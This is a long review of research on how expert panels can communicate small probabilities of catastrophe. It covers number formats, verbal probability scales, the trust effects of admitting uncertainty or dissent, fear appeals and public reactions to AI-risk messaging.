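### What each number format does

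A percentage always has the same denominator, so readers can see that 3% is more than 0.3%. Very small percentages and decimals are harder to take in because they become strings of zeros. In another study Sunstein cites, people heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

Writing a chance of 0.00000025 as 1 in 4 million gets rid of the zeros. But a reader comparing 1 in 4 million with 1 in 400,000 has to remember that the larger number means less risk. A panel describing several risks can avoid this problem by using the same denominator throughout, such as 1 in 4 million and 10 in 4 million.

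Natural frequencies express a probability as a count of cases. For example, of 100 asteroids with orbits as uncertain as that of 2024 YR4 in February 2025, about 3 would hit Earth. This makes the panel state what its 3% is a percentage of, but people may picture the 3 and forget the 100. LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's book on judgement, describes a choice between an urn with one winning marble in 10 and another with eight in 100. Some 30 to 40% of students chose the second urn, which has more winning marbles but a lower chance of winning. Stating both the 3 hits and the 97 misses reminds people of the total. If an event has no comparable cases, however, the 100 cases are imaginary, and a frequency can make a guess look as if it were based on past events.

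Comparisons with familiar risks give a number some meaning, but they don't remove the influence of emotion. In experiments reported by Sunstein, Peter Sandman and colleagues described equal risks from nuclear waste, which angers people, and from radon, which usually doesn't. People felt more threatened by the waste, and the gap was about as large as the one produced by a 4,000-fold difference in actual risk. Comparisons with normal risk levels shrank the gap to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

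A comparison can also mislead by matching the probability of a catastrophe to that of an event that does much less harm. Saying that a global disaster is no more likely than a fatal car crash leaves out how many people would die. Comparisons to games of chance avoid this problem because they don't imply any particular amount of harm. For example, a 3.1% chance is almost exactly the chance of tossing five heads in a row, which is 1 in 32. But a coin toss may not evoke the feelings of risk that Kunreuther and colleagues think people need.

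An event that is unlikely in any one year is more likely to happen at some point over several decades. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years is 0.99^30, or 74%. The chance of at least one flood is therefore 26%. This is slightly less than the 30% found by adding the annual chances, because that sum counts periods with more than one flood more than once. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one flood is 39%.

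Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested such figures in six experiments with high stakes. As they expected, the longer span made people choose protection more often. The effect persisted as people made repeated decisions and saw what happened, although the researchers had worried it would fade. The size of the cumulative probability accounted for much of the effect, but people became less sensitive to it over very long periods.

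The paper shows why the period matters by comparing a 26% chance over 30 years with a 26% chance over 200 years, which is only 0.15% a year. A panel could make almost any recurring hazard look alarming by choosing a long enough period. An honest panel would choose a period that matches a decision, such as the length of a mortgage or the life of a building. The probability of an impact predicted for a single date, as with 2024 YR4, does not accumulate over time.

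The calculation also depends on the panel knowing the annual chance. Suppose its 1% is the average of two equally plausible estimates, 0.1% and 1.9%. Over 30 years, these give cumulative chances of 3% and 44%, which average 23%, so the familiar 26%, calculated from the 1% average, would overstate the panel's own view. The range from 3% to 44% is more informative for the audience than either 23% or 26%.

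### Words against numbers

Audiences usually prefer numbers, but panels often use words because their judgements don't feel precise enough to quantify. Vague words also help forecasters keep their credibility after an error, according to the review of earlier research in *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025).

The IPCC's solution was to give seven phrases fixed meanings. Bodenberger and Thommes asked 149 British adults what percentage they attached to five of these phrases.

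| IPCC phrase | Official range | Median reading | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 92% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Likely | 66–100% | 70% | 69% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 47% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 27% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 10% |

Typical readers understood the middle of the scale well but misread the ends. They took "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5%, though officially it means at most 1%, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 95%. Even readers who know the official meaning can't tell from the phrase whether a probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Astronomers have a separate scale for asteroids, the Torino Scale, which combines the probability of an impact with its energy.

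The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found similar errors when they gave people sentences from IPCC reports, including in a 2014 study covering 24 countries. Readers took extreme phrases to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as a lower probability and "very unlikely" as a higher one. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning, and worked better than a separate conversion table.

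English may lack words for very small chances. McClelland and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues in which one person saw a probability as a slice of a pie chart and had to convey it to a partner without numbers. Pairs conveyed probabilities between 15% and 85% well, but partners overestimated lower ones.

The severity of an outcome also distorts how people interpret probability words. In 1990 Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported that the number people attach to a probability word in a medical statement depends on how common and how serious the condition is. The two influences are hard to separate because serious conditions are often rare. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) therefore varied how bad an environmental outcome was without changing how common it was. In three studies, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was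 worse. One possible reason is that underestimating the chance of a severe harm is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

The word "doubtful" also draws attention to an event not happening, while "possible" draws attention to it happening, whatever number each word brings to mind. According to research cited by Bodenberger and Thommes, even a low percentage tends to make people focus on the event happening. Someone who would be alarmed by "a 3% chance of impact" could therefore dismiss the risk if told "it is unlikely that the asteroid will hit".

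Stating a probability as a number makes its meaning precise but doesn't necessarily stop people from overreacting to it. Bodenberger and Thommes also gave people lottery tickets that might win £2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning was worth 2 pence on average, but people asked for about 75 pence whether they read "1%" or "exceptionally unlikely". Those in the top half of a numeracy test asked for considerably less than those in the bottom quarter. The tickets offered a chance of winning money, so the results are less direct evidence of how people exaggerate small risks.

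Language models now explain expert findings to many readers, and they can also misuse probability words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues that found substantial differences between how expert panels and the public interpret these words. They had nine models, most of them small, choose among the seven IPCC phrases to describe simulated predictions. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was.

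*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative phrases. Asking the models to explain their answers did not reliably correct this. If a panel writes only "very unlikely", people who read a model's summary of its report may therefore come away with a higher probability than the panel intended.

### Writing the sentence

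In February 2025 a panel following this evidence might have written: "The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 will hit Earth in December 2032 is about 3%. Of 100 asteroids with orbits this uncertain, about 3 would hit and 97 would miss. That is roughly the chance of tossing five heads in a row." If its house style required "very unlikely", the panel would put the 3% in the same sentence. For a chance of 1 in 100,000, a panel should add one familiar risk that is more likely and one that is less likely, and say that the comparison is only about probability. It should give a cumulative figure only for a recurring hazard, and include the annual figure with it.

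Researchers have tested the parts of this advice mostly on mild outcomes. McClelland and colleagues put $40 at risk, and the electric shock was hypothetical and harmless. Perfors and Van Dam, in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, offered people choices with as little as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all their points and their cash bonus. Questions about cancer or a chemical accident involved deaths, but the payments were hypothetical and the disasters were far smaller than a global one.

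It is hard to say how people would react to the risk of a larger catastrophe. If it frightens them, the shock experiment suggests that the probability will matter less. If it seems unreal, more of them may dismiss it. A panel can find out by applying Weinstein and Sandman's check to its own draft, giving each group of readers a different probability. It should look at the spread of answers as well as the average, because a group in which half ignore the warning and half are terrified can have the same average as one in which everyone is moderately concerned.

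## Whether admitting uncertainty or disagreement costs experts trust

A person can understand a panel's estimate of a 3% chance and still not believe the panel. Researchers who test whether admitting uncertainty or disagreement reduces trust usually ask separately about trust in the number and trust in its source. A reader may reasonably rely less on an uncertain estimate without thinking less of the people who admitted the uncertainty.

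### Ranges and vague caveats

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw no range but read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the writers of the text on seven-point scales.

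| Average rating | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either rating, while the verbal caveat lowered both. Researchers compare such results across studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. Across the four online experiments, the verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by a small but statistically significant 0.15, and trust in the source by a negligible 0.03.

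The fourth experiment used migration statistics, a more contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but admitting uncertainty affected their trust in the same way as everyone else's.

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, neither addition changed trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. This was a realistic test of ranges but not of verbal caveats, because readers in the earlier experiments had not taken "estimated" as a sign of uncertainty.

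Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a numerical range reduces trust less than a verbal caveat because its precision makes admitting uncertainty look less like incompetence. The verbal caveat may also have made the numbers seem far more uncertain than the range did. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, but readers told that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess how much.

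The format of a range also affects trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had no detectable effect on trust in the number. Writing the same range as "±99,000", or leaving out the central estimate, lowered trust (d of about 0.35). A panel should therefore give its best estimate and both ends of the range.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested how a numerical range and a verbal caveat affected trust among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly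 reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

Kerr and colleagues' second study, with 2,309 British people, included a forecast. Some participants read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, and others that about 591 a day would die in the coming week. The range for the forecast was much wider, at 371 to 1,081, but neither range had a detectable effect on trust in the number or the source. However, they cite an earlier study in which a range around projected Covid deaths reduced people's trust in scientists.

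No format raised trust in either of their studies. Experts who gave a range lost little by being open, but they gained nothing immediately.

Giving a range may not harm trust partly because readers make little use of it. In the British Covid study, people who saw the range considered the number no more uncertain than did people who saw only the estimate. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, perceived uncertainty barely changed, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare it with. This should worry a panel more than a small loss of trust. A panel whose range is 0.3% to 10% may need to tell readers that this is unusually wide.

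Some people also react badly to expressions of uncertainty, which average results don't show. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### When the first statement proves wrong

Advocates of openness expect it to help most when the evidence changes, and an experiment with a single message cannot test that. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022) therefore gave 328 British adults an announcement and then contradicted it. They ran the experiment in November 2020, before most people had heard how effective the Covid vaccines were.

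Participants imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. In the confident version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said it would reduce infections enough to end restrictions. In the cautious version, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then read that the most reliable research suggested it was closer to 40% effective.

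The researchers had expected the cautious version to reduce trust at first, but both groups trusted the representative equally. After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but more among those who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34). Their willingness to get vaccinated also fell more.

The cautious representative was also wrong, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. So caution helped even when the range was too narrow. But the two announcements also differed in their explanations and promises, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the range.

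In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested how 800 people reacted to a false reassurance. A fictitious health authority announced that a new Covid vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle, but new data then showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty in its first statement. Explaining why it was uncertain did not appear to do any harm.

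For *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran an experiment with 2,165 British people in December 2020. They gave each person a manufacturer's estimate of either a vaccine's effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Some people saw only the central estimate, and others saw the same estimate with a range. A later update put the true figure at the bad end of that range. After this bad news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate.

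Giving a range helped less for side effects, and the effect was not statistically significant. The risk had tripled from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of those who had seen no range said the vaccine was as safe as they had expected. People who cannot tell two tiny probabilities apart may not notice when an expert revises one to the other, so a range around a tiny probability may do little to protect a panel. However, the experiment measured views of the vaccine, not trust in the manufacturer.

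A panel on tail risks also has to consider how people will judge it if the catastrophe happens. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which participants learned of a terrorist attack and then saw earlier forecasts. Participants found forecasters more credible and less blameworthy if the forecasters had communicated uncertainty. But a study of unlikely geological events found no evidence that uncertain forecasts lost less credibility than certain ones. A panel that gave a catastrophe a 3% chance can't count on its caveats to protect its reputation afterwards.

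Some people say that a lack of openness made them more sceptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people may blame official messages for doubts they already had.

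### Disagreement among experts

A panel may be uncertain because its data are limited or because its members disagree, and audiences react differently to the two. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments (38,947 participants) by the kind of uncertainty in the message. They counted an effect as negative if people became less inclined to believe the message, find it credible or follow its advice.

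| Kind of uncertainty | What the audience learns | Overall effects |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The estimate has a range, margin of error or probability | Positive or none |
| Deficient | Some relevant facts are still unknown | Mixed |
| Scientific | Future research could change what scientists now believe | Mixed, from few studies |
| Consensus | Experts or studies disagree | Negative or none |

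The review slightly understates the harm of giving ranges, since van der Bles and colleagues' pooled results showed a small loss of trust in the number. Gustafson and Rice classed the verbal caveat, which was more damaging, as "deficient uncertainty".

The review's findings on disagreement are less discouraging for an open panel than they first appear. Seventeen of the 48 publications reported a negative effect of disagreement, but only four of these recorded an overall loss of credibility, though several did not measure it. Ten found that readers thought scientists were less certain. Readers are right to think so when scientists really do disagree, unless a report exaggerates the disagreement.

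*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies. Disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12), but its average effect on credibility (d = −0.08) could have been due to chance. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09).

The effect of dissent also depends on who the dissenter is. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 320 people. Participants read short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. They trusted the first scientist less when the critic was an expert in the relevant field than when the critic specialised in another field. Participants outside the student sample largely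 ignored whether the critic had a vested interest.

Every article included a critic, so these experiments cannot show how much readers would have trusted the first scientist without one. They do suggest that a panel publishing a dissent should state the dissenter's field. It should also explain why any conflict of interest matters, because many readers won't work that out themselves.

### Consensus wording or published dissent

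If eight members of a ten-member panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other two put it at 20%, the average is 5.6%, which no member believes. If the panel agrees on the IPCC's term "very unlikely", which means a chance of 10% or less, it misrepresents the two members who said 20%. A range of 2% to 20% includes every estimate, but readers may think that all ten members are unsure rather than split into two camps.

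Publishing a panel's disagreement gives readers the most information, but disagreement is also the kind of uncertainty most likely to put them off. Gustafson and Rice cite evidence that people prefer ambiguity to conflict. A panel could therefore begin with a precise range that all its members accept as a fair summary of their views, then say how many hold each view and why. None of these experiments tested this approach.

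The experiments on disagreement usually compare a message that mentions it with one that does not. But a panel such as the UN's scientific panel on AI cannot be sure that a dissent left out of its report will stay out of the news. If a dissenting member later speaks to a reporter, the public learns of the disagreement after reading a unanimous statement. Batteux and colleagues' results suggest that the panel would then lose more trust than if it had disclosed the disagreement at the start. However, their participants learned of a contradictory study, not that experts had hidden a disagreement.

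Agreement among experts does not persuade everyone. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, who varied the share of experts that agreed about environmental policy, using figures such as 60%, 80% and 98%. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who already trusted scientists, but reduced it among those who did not. Near-unanimity may have made distrustful people suspect collusion. A panel that presents a united view may therefore be least persuasive to distrustful people, who are the hardest for it to reach.

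When panel members really disagree, the evidence favours publishing the dissent, with the number of members on each side. The measured loss of credibility is small on average, and consensus wording would mislead readers about what the experts think. The case for consensus wording is stronger when the members agree on the risk and differ only over details that would not affect anyone's decision.

### From ordinary statistics to catastrophes

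Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, admitting uncertainty made no detectable difference. Most used fictitious communicators, so participants had no history with the source. A real panel has a reputation and may have critics who will use its caveats against it.

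Most of these experiments asked people what they thought of an ordinary statistic after reading it once. People risk nothing by saying they trust an unemployment figure that turns out to be wrong, but heeding a warning of catastrophe could mean leaving home or paying for years of preparation.

Recent experiments are not necessarily closer to that situation. Van Antwerpen and colleagues used politically neutral scientific claims, including one about how high a species of bird flies on moonlit nights. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, used journalism about brain imaging. They suggest that trust may depend on whether scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers will tolerate. Neither study involved a catastrophic risk or repeated revisions.

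The vaccine experiments each tested a single revision, but NASA revised the impact probability of 2024 YR4 several times. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people get used to frequent changes or lose a little more trust with each one.

In Gustafson and Rice's review, the study most like a disaster warning is a 2018 experiment on earthquake risk by Nakayachi and colleagues, with 750 participants. People trusted scientists more when an estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. This result is encouraging for panels on tail risks, but most people know what an earthquake is and that scientists cannot predict one exactly. They may be less forgiving of uncertainty about a danger they have never encountered.

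### Trust that a source deserves

Even if openness is harmless, whether experts should try to persuade remains an open question. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones based on the Cambridge group's five rules. The participants were 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid vaccine when they were recruited in April 2021. Some read a text adapted from the National Health Service website that encouraged vaccination and simply called the vaccines safe and effective. Others read a version that presented vaccination as a personal choice, stated how often side effects occurred, described the uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings.

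The balanced text scored 5.39 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale and the persuasive text 5.28, which was not a significant difference. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, while the 14% with the most favourable views trusted the persuasive text slightly more. This pattern would fit a hypothesis from Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They hypothesised that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more when the evidence supported what people already believed. A panel's caveats might therefore reassure sceptics about its honesty but annoy people who were already worried.

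In a second experiment, about nuclear power, people found the balanced text more trustworthy overall, but those who read the persuasive text expressed stronger support for nuclear power. A message can apparently persuade people even when they trust it less, so a panel would choose a different text depending on whether it measured only support or only trust. Neither measure shows whether readers understood the risks.

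A panel's message is better judged by whether it helps people tell careful panels from careless ones than by whether it raises trust, because some panels do not deserve more trust. Suppose two panels assessing different risks each announce a 3% chance of catastrophe. The evidence supports the first panel's estimate, but the second overlooked a fault in its model and should have said 30%. A change of wording that makes the public trust both panels more would help people judge the first risk but mislead them about the second.

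Some losses of trust are therefore desirable. Kerr and colleagues cite research in which people rated a message as less trustworthy if it described its evidence as low-quality. An adviser who saw that drop in trust as a harm would tell panels to omit the description. Van der Bles and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning how uncertain it is. A panel whose 3% estimate is based on hunches should want the public to rely on that estimate less than on the astronomers' 3%.

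## Whether warnings of catastrophe produce action, panic or fatalism

People can understand a panel's estimate, trust the panel and still do nothing. Advocates of forceful warning think fear will lead people to act, while advocates of restraint think it will make them disengage. Officials have often worried that warnings will cause panic. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to take a precaution, such as getting vaccinated.

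### How threat and efficacy combine

In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages persuade people in some studies and backfire in others. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the model to environmental and technological risks.

According to the model, people respond to a warning by first judging the threat's severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they give the message no more thought, and even excellent advice has no effect.

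If a threat seems serious, people then consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When a warning contains no advice, they judge both from experience and existing beliefs.

The size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines what they do. Someone who fears skin cancer and believes that sunscreen prevents it will use sunscreen, which Witte calls danger control. Someone just as afraid who thinks it is too late for sunscreen will try to get rid of the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the warning is manipulative. Witte calls this fear control, and a fatalist's refusal to think about a danger is an example.

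People switch from danger control to fear control at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. If someone rates the efficacy of a precaution at 5 out of 10, raising the perceived threat from 2 to 4 makes them more likely to take the precaution, but raising it to 7 makes them give up. The higher people rate efficacy, the stronger a warning can be before they give up, so someone who rates it at 1 gives up almost immediately.

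These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has a common scale for threat and efficacy. A panel therefore can't use the model to find its audience's critical point in advance. Researchers can also explain nearly any failure afterwards by saying that efficacy was too low.

A panel on tail risks may lose its audience at the first judgement, because it has to say that the harm is unlikely, and this makes people feel less susceptible. Witte gives the US radon campaign as an example of a warning that failed in this way. In 1988 federal health and environmental officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes. The test was cheap and simple, and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but the public barely responded. People assumed their own radon levels were below average and underestimated how dangerous the gas was.

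Efficacy is the harder problem when people do take the danger seriously. Witte counts nuclear reactor accidents among the hazards that people dread but don't know how to guard against. She suggests that people living next to a reactor may deny the danger, ignore it or protest angrily, and treats all three as fear control. That seems wrong for some protests. Residents can't make a reactor safer themselves, but they may be able to push a government to do so. The same is true of asteroids and advanced AI, where efficacy depends mostly on whether people think governments and companies can act and will listen to them.

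### What fear appeals achieve

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments on 248 separate samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a less frightening one or with no message. Averaged across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, fear appeals had a modest effect in the intended direction (d = 0.29). The researchers found no kind of message, recommended action or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

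| What the message did | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Included efficacy statements | 0.43 | 92 |
| Left them out | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stressed both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stressed susceptibility only | 0.43 | 20 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Stressed neither | 0.12 | 17 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

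Messages that assured people that the recommended action worked, or that they could carry it out, had about twice the effect of messages without such assurances, which fits Witte's model. But messages without assurances still had a positive effect, which is evidence against the stronger prediction that frightening people without assuring them in these ways makes matters worse.

Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). This comparison used only 21 samples, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt somewhat. But a panel has little reason to add fear, because the electric shock experiment suggests that frightened people pay less attention to probability.

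A smaller review, *Threatening communication* by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), supports Witte more strongly. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and six studies qualified. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

The two reviews may disagree partly because a message without efficacy statements doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. Most smokers already know that they could quit, so a frightening message about smoking can work without telling them. Few people know what they could do about an AI takeover. For such unfamiliar dangers, the smaller review may be the better guide, although it covers only six studies.

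The results on severity are less encouraging for panels. When panels warn about a tail risk, they can honestly say that the harm would be severe, but not that it is likely to reach people. Messages that stressed severity alone improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was unclear (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). Any one person's chance of being hurt by asteroid 2024 YR4 was far below 3%, because a strike would have damaged only a local region. A vivid description of the crater could therefore have raised concern without leading anyone to prepare.

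Trippenbach and colleagues argue for restraint partly on the grounds that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from terror management theory, the research tradition behind this argument, and the data supported none of them. When researchers measured effects on the same day, messages that mentioned death had a positive average effect (0.16), though a smaller one than other messages (0.34). In 18 samples where messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning, the average effect was slightly negative (−0.11) but could have been due to chance.

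More than four-fifths of the samples concerned health, and more than half consisted of university students. Participants could usually protect themselves by changing their own habits, which is rarely possible with a global catastrophe. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 samples, so fear may not have caused all of the effect. A minority may also have given up even though the average effect was positive.

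### Gloomy messages about climate change

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries, that tested whether gloomy messages have the same effect on easy and difficult actions. Each participant either did one of 11 exercises that experts had proposed to encourage climate action or read a passage from a literary text. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change.

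Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy messages raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, but reduced the number of pages people completed. They also lowered support for climate policy among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. A panel that judged its warning by how widely people shared it would have chosen the gloomy version and missed the other two effects.

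Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the messages may have made planting a few trees seem futile. This would be fatalism, but they did not measure helplessness, and participants may instead have run out of time or patience. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and the number task came last. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation and reading an appeal to work together also reduced planting, though neither is especially gloomy. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the exercises, so time may not explain everything.

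No exercise increased tree planting in the main analysis. In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict the exercises' effects on tree planting. Panels should therefore be wary of trusting their own sense of which wording will lead people to act.

The climate results apply only partly to tail risks, because participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100 and the messages described a harm that is already happening. People warned of a 3% chance of disaster have more room for hope, but they also have an easier excuse to do nothing.

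### Panic and official silence

Sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, who began this work in the early 1950s, defined panic as flight in which people lose self-control and disregard one another. He thought it happened when people felt trapped, powerless and alone. In most disasters, people look for their relatives and help strangers. Those who receive a warning are more likely to doubt it and seek confirmation than to run.

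This research mostly concerns people in the middle of a fire, flood or earthquake, so it is weaker evidence about how people would react to news of a possible catastrophe years away. Such news might lead to hoarding or a fall in share prices without anyone fleeing. Still, the research gives officials little reason to assume that the public will lose control.

In 2008 Lee Clarke and Caron Chess described how officials who expect the public to panic may hold back information that people need. People then cannot prepare for the danger or judge whether officials are handling it well. If the information later comes out, the public also has a reason to distrust the next reassurance.

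Reassurance can fail even when officials believe it. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, authorities elsewhere in Europe told citizens that their countries' reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near the French nuclear power sites at Chinon and Civaux. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of exposure to radioactivity.

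The authorities had tried to reduce the perceived threat, but most of these people were asking about efficacy. A panel worried about causing alarm could explain who would act and how, without changing its estimate of the risk.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers have tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from smaller harms, which themes people find compelling, and whether an earlier date makes a threat more worrying.

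Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

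In experiments, catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses. A panel can apparently discuss extinction without making people forget other harms. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

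A warning can make readers more concerned without making their estimates more accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a warning moves one reader's estimate from zero to 3% and another's from 3% to 50%. Both readers are more concerned, but the warning has corrected the first and misled the second.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people take political action, such as signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Every respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most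 demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method is good at ranking messages, but one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, and it did not record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. The team's focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce political action. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

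The Seismic Foundation and its partners were also looking for messages that would mobilise the public. A message can mobilise people very effectively and still mislead them about how likely a harm is.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a danger feels more real when it is forecast to arrive sooner. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in a study summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. The texts described experts who expected AI to replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The survey took place in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than two years away.

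Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses than later ones, or increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found more concern than in the control group but no change in policy views. People may not have believed the early dates, or may have thought the proposed policies would not help. Losing a job is far from a global catastrophe, but the result suggests that a panel would gain little by emphasising the earliest date in its range.

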